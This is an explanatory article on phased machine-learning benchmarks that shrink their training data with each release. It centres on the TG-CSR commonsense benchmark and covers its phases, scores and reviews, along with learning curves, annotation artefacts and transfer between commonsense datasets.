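# Phased benchmarks that shrink their training data with each release

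## What is a phased benchmark with shrinking training data?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with correct answers and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks are released all at once, but a phased benchmark is released in a planned series of phases, each with its own data and rules. In one version, the organisers supply less training data in each phase and none in the last. The clearest example among tests of language models is TG-CSR, a commonsense benchmark that Santos, Shen and colleagues announced with four such phases in *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense* (2022). They suspected that systems were doing well on earlier commonsense tests by picking up statistical quirks of the training data that had little to do with common sense.

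### Training, development and test sets

A benchmark is built from labelled examples, each a test-style question paired with its correct answer. In a yes-or-no commonsense test, a labelled example might be the question "How long did Maria boil the egg?", the candidate answer "two days" and the label "no".

Organisers usually divide these examples into parts. Builders fit their system to the training set, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. They then measure it on the test set, which must be unseen, meaning that the builders did not already train on those questions (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). In the chapter *Logistic Regression* of their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin also describe a development set, which builders use between training and testing to tune settings and choose the best version of a system. If a team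 tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the highest development score, part of that version's lead is luck with those particular questions. The test score is free of that luck if the team uses the test set only at the end.

Every example used for training leaves one fewer for testing, and a small test set may not represent the task well.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their test scores. To keep the test fair, the organisers publish the questions but withhold the answers. Entrants run their systems on the questions and upload the predictions, and a server compares these with the hidden answers and posts a score. Each score reveals a little about the answers, so entrants who submit many times can tune their systems to the test set without seeing the answers themselves. In competitions on the platform Kaggle, which Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied, one set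 of withheld answers determines the public ranking throughout, and a separate test set, used only once, determines the final ranking.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes benchmarking as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. A phased benchmark with shrinking training data still ranks models on a test set, but provides less training data with each release.

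### Fine-tuning, few-shot and zero-shot evaluation

Before a language model is used on a benchmark, its developers pretrain it to predict the next word across billions of words of text, which gives it a great deal of general knowledge. Builders can then use labelled examples from the benchmark in two ways.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. It makes lasting changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Few-shot evaluation leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few labelled examples before the question in the prompt, the text the model is given. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the model loses whatever it picks up from these examples when the conversation ends. They also think the examples mainly convey the task and the expected form of the answer, since even examples with wrong answers can improve results. Zero-shot evaluation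 gives the model only an instruction and the question.

These terms became common with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In that paper, "few-shot" typically meant a few dozen examples in the prompt, and "one-shot" meant a single example. Fine-tuning produced strong scores on many benchmarks, but few-shot evaluation needed far less data for each task and carried less risk that the model would learn the peculiarities of one dataset. A similar worry motivated TG-CSR.

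Santos and colleagues, however, call the benchmark itself "few-shot" because its public release contains only a few training and development examples. An entrant who fine-tuned a model on all of them would not be doing few-shot evaluation as the GPT-3 researchers defined it. Current textbooks use the prompt-based meaning, and it is the safer one to assume when a paper does not specify.

"Zero-shot" describes only the test conditions, not what the model saw in training. A model with no examples in its prompt may have seen thousands of similar questions in pretraining, or the test questions themselves, a problem researchers call contamination. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, evaluators of models trained on the web neither know nor control what those models have already seen. Benchmark organisers can cut only the labelled examples they publish themselves.

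### The F1 score

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a misleading score for a yes-or-no test when one answer is much more common than the other. The *Logistic Regression* chapter gives the example of a pie company that wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is right 99.99% of the time but finds none of the tweets the company wants.

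The F1 score avoids this by counting only what happens around the "yes" answers. Suppose a commonsense test has 100 pairs of a question and a candidate answer, and that "yes" is correct for 20 of them. A system says "yes" 15 times. Twelve of those are right (true positives) and three are wrong (false positives). It has missed the other eight correct pairs (false negatives). Then:

- Precision, the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right, is 12 / (12 + 3) = 0.80.
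- Recall, the share of the correct pairs that the system found, is 12 / (12 + 8) = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60), or about 0.69.

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two numbers than an ordinary average is, so a system cannot make up for poor recall with excellent precision. The same system's accuracy is 89%, because it also correctly answered "no" 77 times. A system that always answers "no" would have 80% accuracy but an F1 of 0. One that always answers "yes" would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.20, which gives an F1 of 0.33. Its precision depends on how many of the pairs are correct, so even a useless strategy can score differently on two test sets.

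### Saturation

Benchmarks become less useful as methods improve. For years, researchers tested new techniques on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and researchers regard it as essentially solved.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If two systems score 95% and 96% on a test of 200 questions, they differ by two questions, and a different set of questions could easily reverse their order. When the top scores are bunched together well below that limit, the paper calls it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.

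Models can saturate a benchmark because they have mastered the task, or because they exploit an annotation artefact, an accidental pattern in the data that predicts the label without the skill. For example, if the same people write the training and test sets and tend to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, a system could learn from the training set to prefer long answers and then do well on the test set. Both cases look the same on a leaderboard, so phased benchmarks shrink the training data to try to rule out the second.

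### A schedule that runs down to zero

For example, the organisers of a hypothetical benchmark might write 220 labelled pairs on each of four everyday topics and publish one topic per phase.

| Phase | Topic | Training examples | Development examples | Test questions | Labelled examples published so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooking | 80 | 40 | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | Moving house | 40 | 20 | 160 | 180 |
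| 3 | A day at the beach | 20 | 10 | 190 | 210 |
| 4 | A visit to the doctor | 0 | 0 | 220 | 210 |

In phase 1, a team can fine-tune a model on 80 examples about cooking and use another 40 to choose between versions. By phase 3, it has only 20 training examples, few enough to fit into a prompt, and ten for checking its choices. In phase 4, it must submit a system without having seen any labelled pairs about visits to the doctor, so it can't use the release to test which prompt wording works best for this topic or how confident the model should be before it answers "yes". Any bias towards long answers in the phase 4 system must have come from somewhere other than that release.

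Questions no longer used for training move to the test set, which makes later scores more precise. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy (the typical size of its random error) is 4 percentage points on 100 questions and about 2.7 on 220.

Suppose one system gets an F1 of 0.80 in all four phases, while another starts at 0.80 and ends at 0.50. The first evidently does not depend on labelled examples about the topic of the test. The second may have depended on them, but the questions also changed as the training data shrank, so its score may have dropped just because questions about visits to the doctor were harder for it than questions about cooking.

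The last column of the table can mislead, because training data from earlier phases remains available. Each phase adds fewer labelled examples than the one before, but a team that enters phase 4 can still train on the 210 examples from the first three phases, unless the rules forbid it, and can add any other commonsense dataset. The change of topic limits how much this helps. "No training data" in this kind of schedule therefore means only that the phase provides none of its own.

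### Other uses of the word "phase"

On EvalAI, a platform that hosts AI competitions, a phase is a stage within a single competition. *Challenge Phases Setup*, EvalAI's guide for organisers, lists development, validation and testing as typical stages. Each has its own start and end dates, submission limits and leaderboard visibility. The guide's sample competition has a development phase with a private leaderboard and a limit of 100 submissions, and a test phase with a public leaderboard and a limit of 50. Two phases can share one file of hidden answers. None of this changes how much training data entrants receive, and a single release of the invented benchmark above could contain both an EvalAI development phase and a test phase.

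Other evaluation series add data with each round. In a dynamic benchmark, researchers alternate between fitting models and collecting new questions that those models get wrong, so the benchmark gets harder as the models improve. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that researchers there have proved that progress can stall after a few rounds. A shrinking schedule is also meant to keep a test difficult, but it does so by giving builders less training data with each release instead of more examples of what their models get wrong.

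In what follows, "phase" means one release in a planned series.

### What opens the next phase

The organisers also have to decide when to start the next phase. On a calendar-driven schedule, they fix the dates in advance. The invented benchmark, for example, might open a phase every January, April, July and October. Santos and colleagues used this kind of schedule, planning their later phases at regular intervals within 2022. On a score-driven schedule, the organisers wait for results. They might open phase 2 once some system passes an F1 of 0.85 in phase 1, or once the five best systems are too close to tell apart. For benchmarks in general, Akhtar and colleagues recommend both periodic refreshes and procedures for revising or retiring a benchmark when the leading systems become statistically indistinguishable.

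Releasing phases on a fixed calendar is easier. Entrants know how long they have, and the organisers can write all the questions beforehand. But models do not improve on a schedule, so a phase may close while it still separates the best systems well, or stay open for months after it no longer does.

A score trigger responds to what the models can do, but it creates new problems. A phase that attracts few entrants may never end. If a phase closes the first time any system crosses a threshold, and many entrants are near that threshold, the first to cross will often be one that the particular test questions happened to favour. Organisers can reduce this effect by confirming the result on a second set of hidden questions before they open the next phase, but they have to write that set and keep it unused until then.

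## How was TG-CSR staged, and what became of its four phases?

TG-CSR's organisers opened phase 1 on 19 March 2022 and planned to release the other three phases before the end of that year. Three years later the competition page still listed only phase 1, although the team had by then published the correct answers for all four topics.

The organisers worked at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded them through its Machine Common Sense programme.

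### Questions about Chloe's holiday

TG-CSR stands for Theoretically-Grounded Commonsense Reasoning. The theory comes from *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, a 2017 book in which Gordon and Hobbs divide everyday knowledge into categories. The organisers used nine of them: time, space, goals, scheduling, activities, world states, emotions, physical entities and values (quantities, such as how many people can sleep in a small tent). Every question is labelled with one category, so a researcher could check whether a model reasons well about time but badly about emotions. The organisers thought the field lacked this kind of check, since it had dozens of commonsense tests but no evidence that they covered the whole range of common sense.

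In *An experimental study measuring human annotator categorization agreement on commonsense sentences*, Santos, Kejriwal and colleagues had annotators sort 200 sentences from another organisation's benchmark into eight of the categories, to test whether people can apply them consistently. Some categories overlap. For example, the answer to a question about when to do something can be a clock time, such as 10 a.m., or another event, such as "after eating breakfast". The organisers classified these questions by the kind of answer, so a question whose answers are times counts as a time question.

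Each topic has a short background story. In phase 1, "vacationing abroad", a woman named Chloe is planning a holiday in another country with some friends. *TG-CSR* (Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues, 2023), which describes the finished dataset, includes this time question from the topic: "What is a reasonable time to spend outside a hotel during a vacation?" Two of the candidate answers are "between 1 and 2 hours" and "around 2/3 of the day". A system judges one question-answer pair at a time and outputs 1 if the answer is a good fit and 0 otherwise.

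The organisers first wrote a separate list of answers for each question, with one or more correct answers in each list. They then pooled the lists within each category, so all the time-related questions about Chloe's holiday have the same candidate answers. Each category has two to five questions and about ten answers, so the 331 question-answer pairs in phase 1 come from only about 33 questions.

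Six annotators rated each pair from 1 to 4, where 1 meant a bad fit, 2 "not sure", 3 a good fit and 4 a very good fit. The organisers counted 1 and 2 as "no" and 3 and 4 as "yes", then took the majority. A "no" in the answer key can therefore mean that an answer is wrong or that the annotators could not tell. For example, if "around 2/3 of the day" received hypothetical scores of 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, it would have five votes for "yes", and a system that outputs 1 (for "yes") would be right. If "between 1 and 2 hours" received 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the correct label would be "no", but three of the five "no" votes would come from people who were unsure.

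All six annotators belonged to the two institutes. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) reports that three were PhD students and three were researchers on the project. They worked separately and did not see the category names. They disagreed about how to pack a suitcase and whether wine belongs at a picnic. The organisers removed the pairs on which no agreement was reached.

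### The plan for four phases

For phase 1, the organisers split the 331 pairs into 81 for training, 77 for development and 173 for testing, and published the labels for all but the test set. Entrants uploaded their predictions to CodaLab, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and received an F1 score straight away. In the rules on CodaLab's *TG-CSR* (2022), the organisers asked entrants not to read or answer the development or test questions themselves, but had no obvious way to enforce this.

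The later phases were to use three new topics: bad weather, a camping vacation and a dental cleaning. The test sets would grow as the training and development sets shrank to nothing. The organisers had already written the questions for all three topics, and expected to make only minor changes in response to feedback on phase 1.

The TG-CSR team said the phases would be similar in total size but did not announce sizes for the middle phases, so nobody outside the team knew how steeply the training data would fall. Kejriwal and colleagues later gave the number of pairs for each topic. They also counted the pairs in a second version, in which the team had rewritten each pair as a statement to mark true or false.

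| Topic | Question-answer pairs | True/false statements | Subject of one time question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacationing abroad | 331 | 326 | Hours to spend away from the hotel |
| Bad weather | 297 | 297 | How far ahead forecasters issue hurricane warnings |
| Camping vacation | 340 | 340 | How long it takes to put up a small tent |
| Dental cleaning | 224 | 224 | When to book the next two appointments |

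These totals limit what the missing schedule could have been. If phase 2 was to be about bad weather, a test set larger than phase 1's 173 pairs would have left at most 123 for training and development, compared with 158 in phase 1. If dental cleaning was to come last, all 224 of its pairs would have been test questions. That is only about 30% more than in phase 1, because the topic has a third fewer pairs than the first.

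The sample questions also require different knowledge. A person can estimate how long a small tent takes to put up from general experience of tents or similar jobs, but it helps to have lived somewhere with hurricanes to know how far ahead forecasters issue hurricane warnings. The change of subject alone could have lowered scores between those two phases.

### The first scores

The organisers tested four models from the T0 family on phase 1. T0 is a language model fine-tuned on many existing datasets, all rewritten as prompts, so that it can attempt new tasks without examples. The versions differ in size and in the number of datasets used for fine-tuning.

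| System | Parameters | Datasets used for fine-tuning | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0-small | 3 billion | Question answering, summarisation, sentiment, paraphrase and other tasks | 8% |
| T0 | 11 billion | Same as T0-small | 15% |
| T0+ | 11 billion | Same as T0, plus datasets from GPT-3's evaluation | 0% |
| T0++ | 11 billion | Same as T0+, plus datasets from SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests | 60.3% |
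| Random guessing | – | – | 35% |
| Human annotators | – | – | 79.9% |

The organisers calculated the human score by treating each annotator's labels in turn as correct, scoring the majority view of the other annotators against them, and averaging the results. This gave 79.9% on the test set and 80.5% across all 331 pairs.

The organisers saw the gap of almost 20 points between T0++ and people as support for their claim that TG-CSR is harder for purely statistical models than earlier tests were. The other three scores are all below random guessing, and T0+'s F1 of 0 means that it did not correctly identify a single good answer. The organisers found that the models tended to answer "no" to most pairs. This lowers a model's score regardless of its knowledge of holidays, so the low scores are weak evidence about common sense.

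A program that always answers "yes" provides a useful baseline for the scores. Kejriwal and colleagues report that the annotators' labels for Chloe's topic, coded as 0 and 1, have a standard deviation of 0.457. The standard deviation of such labels is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of ones, so p is about 0.30 or 0.70. The lower figure is far more likely because most of the pooled answers were written for some other question, and it also fits the random baseline. If about 30% of the test pairs are correct, the always-"yes" program has an F1 of about 0.46. T0++ scores 14 points higher than that, while the other three models score far lower.

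An entrant could have used the development set to correct a bias towards "no". The organisers gave the T0 models none of the 81 training pairs supplied in Phase 1, so the published baselines were in effect zero-shot and do not show how much such tuning would have helped. T0++ differed from T0+, a model of the same size, in its training on other datasets.

The organisers also gave T0++ the story and a question without the candidate answers, and had it write its own answer. Six of its answers closely matched an option that the annotators had marked as good, and one matched an option marked as bad. Most of the others matched nothing on the list, but many were sensible. For example, when the options included "frustrated" and "angry", the model wrote "upset". The organisers concluded that such models might help people write future questions. The experiment also suggests that the yes-or-no answers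 understated T0++'s knowledge of some topics, although seven matches are too few to measure by how much.

### The journal's objections

In 2022 Santos, Shen and colleagues submitted their paper on the benchmark, *A Theoretically-Grounded Benchmark for the Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*, to the *Semantic Web* journal for an issue on neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. In the published reviews, dated August and September, one reviewer recommended rejection and two asked for major revisions. The journal rejected the paper.

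The reviewer who wanted the paper rejected objected mainly that it was outside the journal's scope, because the team had built the data in spreadsheets and made no explicit use of semantic-web standards. The reviewer also doubted that low scores for neural models set TG-CSR apart, since earlier commonsense benchmarks had been just as hard when they were new. To show that TG-CSR was better grounded, the team would need to label the questions in those benchmarks with the Gordon and Hobbs categories and compare the results.

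Santos and colleagues had argued that such a small training set would force a model to rely on more fundamental aspects of common sense. Another reviewer asked whether this was true, given that the only system they had tested was a large language model. They had repeatedly presented the benchmark as a test for neuro-symbolic systems but had not tested any.

The same reviewer proposed a different justification for releasing only a few training examples. The team had written the questions by hand under narrow guidelines, so the data probably contained annotation artefacts, and a small training set would limit how much a model could learn from them. On this view, the designers accept that neural systems will lose helpful fine-tuning so that the benchmark can use carefully categorised questions. This seems a better defence of the design than the original one, because it assumes only that a model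 with little training data will have less chance to learn this dataset's quirks, not that it will start to reason.

The third reviewer doubted that a good score on the benchmark could show that a model had learned common sense, because the benchmark would cover only four topics even after the last phase. Giving entrants less labelled data with each phase would not have addressed this concern, since it doesn't change the number of topics.

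This reviewer also asked how the team had divided the pairs into training, development and test sets, and whether a training question could give away the answer to a test question. This is a serious concern because the answers are pooled. If the team divided the data pair by pair, the same question about hotels could be in the training set with one answer and in the test set with another. A model that learned from the first pair that Chloe should spend most of the day out would have a strong hint about the second. Keeping all the pairs for a question in one set would prevent this, but the same candidate answers would still appear in more than one set.

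No one had tested a trained model on the benchmark, and the third reviewer wanted few-shot baselines. The reviewer was also more impressed by T0++ than the organisers were, calling its performance very good for a model given no examples, and wondered whether GPT-3 could already solve the task.

Later publications dealt with several of the complaints:

- The submission said that the team had averaged the annotators' ratings, but a reviewer pointed out that it had really taken a majority vote. The 2023 data paper describes the vote correctly.
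- One reviewer regretted that the team had collected ratings from 1 to 4 and then reduced them to yes or no. The team has since released the original ratings of all six annotators.
- A reviewer asked to see the annotation guidelines. Kejriwal and colleagues reproduce those for the true/false version.
- Two reviewers questioned how the team had measured agreement between annotators. Kejriwal and colleagues analyse it in detail, and a later section uses their results to ask how far scores from different phases are comparable.

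A reviewer also thought that the team had calculated the human score the wrong way round. The usual method, which Kejriwal and colleagues adopted in 2024, scores one annotator against the majority answer of the others. The direction does not affect the F1 score, because swapping the two sets of labels turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa. This swaps precision and recall but leaves their harmonic mean, F1, unchanged.

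TG-CSR did less to address the objections about training and testing. The data paper describes no division into training, development and test sets. Neither that paper nor the 2024 audit reports training a model on TG-CSR or testing a neuro-symbolic system on it. Kejriwal and colleagues say they never used the benchmark to evaluate any commonsense system of their own.

### Answers without phases

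The organisers had expected to be running a zero-shot test on their last topic by late 2022. By then, their paper had been rejected and their competition had attracted few visible entries. The following year they published the whole dataset, including the questions for the three later phases.

The exact date the answers became public is uncertain. *TG-CSR* (2023), the dataset's record on the research repository Zenodo, is dated 25 January 2023, but it is for version 1.2 and replaces a record from 8 May 2023, so the January date probably belongs to an earlier version. The May record, *TG-CSR Annotations* (2023) by Shen, Kejriwal and colleagues, contained the individual annotators' labels. The answer key is the majority of those labels, so anyone with the labels for a topic could work out its answers. By 11 October 2023, when the data paper came out, the correct answers for all four topics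 were available as ready-made files.

Those files include the answers to Chloe's questions, which CodaLab was still using as a hidden test. They also include the answers to the dental cleaning questions, so a final phase built on those questions would have been zero-shot only for entrants who had not downloaded the files and whose models had not been trained on them.

Descriptions of the benchmark lagged behind its release. The Zenodo record says that the public version contains only a few training and validation examples, to avoid overfitting. The abstract of *A Theoretically Grounded Question Answering Data Set for Evaluating Machine Common Sense* (Santos, Shen and colleagues, *Data Intelligence*, February 2024) repeats this and does not mention later phases. By then the public files contained a label for every pair, and a builder could train on as many of them as they liked.

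On 29 March 2025, CodaLab still showed phase 1 as the current phase, with no end date. Its leaderboard had three entries:

| Username | F1 |
|---|---|
| mayankkejriwal | 0.3934 |
| keshen | 0.3729 |
| AliceM | 0.3158 |

The usernames match three members of the team, Mayank Kejriwal, Ke Shen and Alice Mulvehill. All three scores are far below the 0.603 that the team had reported for T0++, and below the roughly 0.46 that a program could expect from always answering "yes". They look more like trial submissions than serious attempts. If the leaderboard is complete, phase 1 did not produce the competing systems that a phased benchmark needs before its second release, when it tests whether scores fall as the training data shrinks.

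In January 2026 the project's website, maintained by USC's Information Sciences Institute, still listed the three other sets of questions as coming in "upcoming phases", so the later phases probably did not open as planned. But the organisers may have stopped updating the site, and a later phase could have had its own CodaLab page, since the existing one covers only the vacation questions in one format.

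### Scores since the release

In April 2024, Kejriwal and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no large language model had exceeded 0.8 accuracy on TG-CSR, though performance had been "reasonably good (0.6 or higher)". They took this as a sign that the benchmark was harder than ComVE, an earlier commonsense test on which much older models had exceeded 0.9. They did not name the models or say whether those models had received any training examples.

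The figure of 0.8 can't be compared directly with the human F1 of 79.9%, because the two are different measures. When Kejriwal and colleagues compared each of the six annotators with the majority of the others, the annotators' accuracy was typically above 85%. The lower figure of 0.6 is close to what a program would score by always answering "no". By the same calculation as before, between 30% and 39% of the labels in each topic are "yes", so such a program would be right 61% to 70% of the time. Some of the models behind the remark may have done little better than that.

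This estimate describes the models of early 2024, and no published result from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced it. Current models are much stronger and may well exceed 0.8, but their training data could include the public answer files.

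## Why should fewer labelled examples keep a task hard?

Santos and colleagues wanted a benchmark on which careful fine-tuning alone could not explain a good score. Shrinking the training data might achieve this for three reasons: systems make more mistakes when they have less to learn from, they are less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the data, and only a system that learns quickly can do well. These reasons are separate, so evidence for one gives little support to the others.

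### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a system's error on new questions changes with the number of labelled examples in its training set. A common formula for it is:

error(n) = a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training examples. The constant c is the error that remains however large n gets, for instance because some of the labels are wrong. The rest, a·n^(−b), is the error that more examples can remove. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b determines how quickly it shrinks as n grows. With the invented values a = 1.2, b = 0.4 and c = 0.10, the curve looks like this:

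| Training examples | Removable error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 13% |
| 81 (as in TG-CSR's phase 1) | 21% | 31% |
| 20 | 36% | 46% |

The error curve is steepest when there are few training examples. Going from 10,000 examples to 81 adds about 18 percentage points of error, and going from 81 to 20 adds about 15 more. An organiser who has already cut the training set to 81 can still make the task much harder by withholding another 61. But always answering "no" in TG-CSR's phase 1 would also give an error of about 31%, so this hypothetical system would have gained nothing useful even from the 81 examples.

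Many real curves have a similar shape. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of big datasets. In all four areas the error fell as a power of n, with b usually between 0.07 and 0.35. A shrinking schedule raises the error much more when b is large. Cutting the training set from 10,000 examples to 81 multiplies the removable error by about 7 if b is 0.4, but only by 1.4 if b is 0.07.

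Better network designs lowered the curves without changing b. This suggests that losing training data would hurt next year's networks in the same proportion as this year's, which is encouraging for benchmark organisers. However, the translation data alone contained 4.5 million sentence pairs, and even a thousandth of that is far more than 81. According to Hestness and colleagues, networks with very small training sets do no better than guessing. The next section covers pretrained models, which have flatter curves.

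The formula cannot describe the last phase of a shrinking schedule, because n^(−b) grows without limit as n approaches zero. With the invented values, the error already exceeds 100% at n = 2. The formula describes what a system gains from examples, but a score at n = 0 depends entirely on what the system could do beforehand. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) adds a random-guess level at the start of the curve, which is 50% for a yes-or-no test with balanced answers and is a sensible starting point for an untrained network. A four-parameter formula in *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) stays finite at zero by replacing n with n + d, as if the system had already seen d examples. But a language model that has read about holidays and dentists could start almost anywhere, so its starting score has to be measured.

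In their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) conclude that the formula often fits well but that no single formula fits every curve. Yan and colleagues measured curves on 265 datasets of tabular data, starting from training sets of 16 examples. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from the expected pattern, in which error falls as the data grows and the gains steadily diminish. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and 28% for a simple kind of neural network. Fewer examples usually mean more mistakes, but a particular system may be an exception.

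Learning curves can also cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression, a simple method, with decision trees on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with logistic regression ahead on small training sets and the trees ahead on large ones. A shrinking schedule could therefore reverse a leaderboard ranking even if neither method had changed. For this reason, Viering and Loog recommend that benchmarks test systems at several training-set sizes. A phased benchmark does this, but it changes the questions at the same time.

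*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) offers one explanation for the shape of these curves that suits commonsense tests particularly well. In the simplest version of its model, a learner can handle a situation only after meeting it in training. The error falls exponentially if all situations are equally common, but as a power law if a few are common and very many are rare. A situation that accounts for one question in a hundred has a 44% chance of being absent from 81 training examples, and practically no chance of being absent from 10,000.

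Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation from one situation to another. It therefore describes a system that can only repeat what it has seen, which is the kind that shrinking the training data should expose. But Novikov also finds that quite different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so organisers could not tell from a falling score how a system got its answers.

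A lack of training data makes any learnable task harder, whether or not the task tests anything useful. A quiz on the capitals of imaginary countries would be impossible without examples, but it wouldn't measure reasoning. Learning curves therefore give organisers reason to expect lower scores with less training data, but they are not evidence that those scores are more meaningful.

### Annotation artefacts

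The argument that scores would be more meaningful rests mainly on annotation artefacts. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, gives an example from datasets in which a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Crowdworkers who had to write a contradiction often added "not" to the original sentence. "Not" therefore predicted the label "contradiction", and models learned to give that answer whenever a sentence contained a negation, which also worked on the test set.

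Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, analyse how such cues arise. They argue that no single word should predict the answer in a test of language understanding, since meaning depends on how words combine. They then imagine an author who thinks up examples at random but has a probability r of discarding, and replacing, any example that combines a certain cue with a certain label. Among the examples that contain the cue, the share with the other label rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r). For instance, if the people writing a test that asks whether a given answer is correct discard a third of the long wrong answers they think up, 60% of the remaining long answers will be correct.

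This bias is easier to detect when the cue appears in more examples. If there is no bias, the share labelled "yes" among n examples with the cue varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.25/n). At the usual 5% significance level, a bias is detectable only if it exceeds about 1.96·√(0.25/n), which is 11 percentage points when n is 81 and 1 point when n is 10,000. The 10-point bias towards long answers would therefore be too small to detect with 81 examples but easy to detect with 10,000.

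These figures understate the threshold for the small training set, because n counts only the examples that contain the cue. If a quarter of the answers are long, a training set of 81 has about 20 long answers, and the threshold rises to 22 points. Gardner and colleagues also set a stricter standard than 5%, because they checked about 28,000 words at once and some would have looked suspicious by chance.

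A neural network uses patterns without testing their significance, but the same noise affects what it learns. Among 20 long answers, chance alone often produces a pattern as strong as the real bias, in either direction. A system that relies on such patterns will learn many false ones and score lower on the test.

Gardner and colleagues have some evidence that models pick up fewer cues from less data. They compared a model fine-tuned on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, with another fine-tuned on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size. They gave each model single words with no context. The SNLI model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the strongest statistical link to that label than for the words with the weakest. For the RTE model, the difference was about 2 points. They attribute the gap to the size of the datasets, which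 is plausible, but the two models also differed, and so did the way the datasets were written.

The main weakness of the argument is that a smaller training set does not remove the bias from the test. In the test, 60% of long answers are still correct, however few long answers the system saw in training, and a larger test set only measures the same bias more precisely. Any system that prefers long answers for a reason other than its training examples will benefit from the bias in every phase.

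To get rid of an artefact, organisers have to change the questions. Gardner and colleagues concluded that small edits to existing questions work best when about half of them change the correct answer. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a little under half of the edits changed the answer, and almost all of the word-level artefacts disappeared, but the artefacts remained in a set of film reviews where every edit changed the label. TG-CSR's pooled answers may help in a similar way, because each answer appears with several questions and is probably wrong for most of them.

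### Transfer between commonsense benchmarks

Two members of the TG-CSR team had already found that high commonsense scores depended heavily on training data that matched the test. In *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, Kejriwal and Shen (2020) fine-tuned a system based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on one benchmark at a time. They tested each version on all five benchmarks, using the public development sets because the test answers were hidden.

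The benchmarks cover different parts of common sense. In aNLI, the system picks the better explanation for two observations. HellaSwag asks what happens next, PIQA how to do practical things with everyday objects, and Social IQA about people's motives and reactions. CycIC mixes many subjects. The table gives the accuracy of each version, in per cent:

| Trained on (examples) | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
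|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI (169,654) | 81.9 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| HellaSwag (39,905) | 68.1 | 83.5 | 69.9 | 51.5 | 35.1 |
| PIQA (16,113) | 68.0 | 56.4 | 75.6 | 51.0 | 37.1 |
| Social IQA (33,410) | 68.8 | 60.4 | 68.7 | 76.9 | 50.8 |
| CycIC (6,570) | 62.8 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 81.1 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 33 | 20 |

On every benchmark, the version trained on that benchmark did best. The others were 7% to 57% less accurate. These percentages understate the gap on benchmarks with two options, where guessing scores 50%. For example, the version trained on CycIC was only 17% less accurate on PIQA, but that difference was half of the PIQA-trained version's advantage over guessing.

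Kejriwal and Shen rejected the explanations that some benchmarks were harder or had more answer options, and concluded that dataset bias was the most plausible one. But their experiment does not isolate the effect of dataset bias. A model can also learn legitimate things from a benchmark's training data, such as which situations come up and what form the answers take, and it would lose that advantage too when the benchmark changed.

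They also never varied the size of a training set, so the study cannot show that a smaller one would have helped. The version trained on CycIC, which had the least training data, did worst on all four of the other benchmarks. CycIC also differs most from the other benchmarks, so size may not be the reason. Still, the table does not support the TG-CSR team's hope that a small training set would push models towards more fundamental common sense.

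The results also hint that some of a model's tendencies come from outside its fine-tuning data. The version fine-tuned on HellaSwag correctly answered 934 HellaSwag questions that all four other versions got wrong. On 340 of these, the four chose the same one of the three wrong options. Four systems choosing among the wrong options independently and at random would have done so about 35 times. (Kejriwal and Shen noted the same pattern on aNLI and PIQA, but those questions have only two options, so systems that are all wrong must choose the same one.) Since the four versions had different fine-tuning data, their shared mistakes probably came from RoBERTa's pretraining or from the wrong options themselves, which were generated to fool machines.

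Cutting a benchmark's training set doesn't remove a preference that a model acquired in pretraining. If that preference matches an artefact in the test, the model benefits without having seen any labelled examples. Training on other benchmarks can have the same effect. A team could fine-tune on all 169,654 examples from aNLI before entering a zero-shot phase, and if both tests were written with the same habit, such as making correct answers longer, the shortcut would carry over.

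### Learning from little as the skill itself

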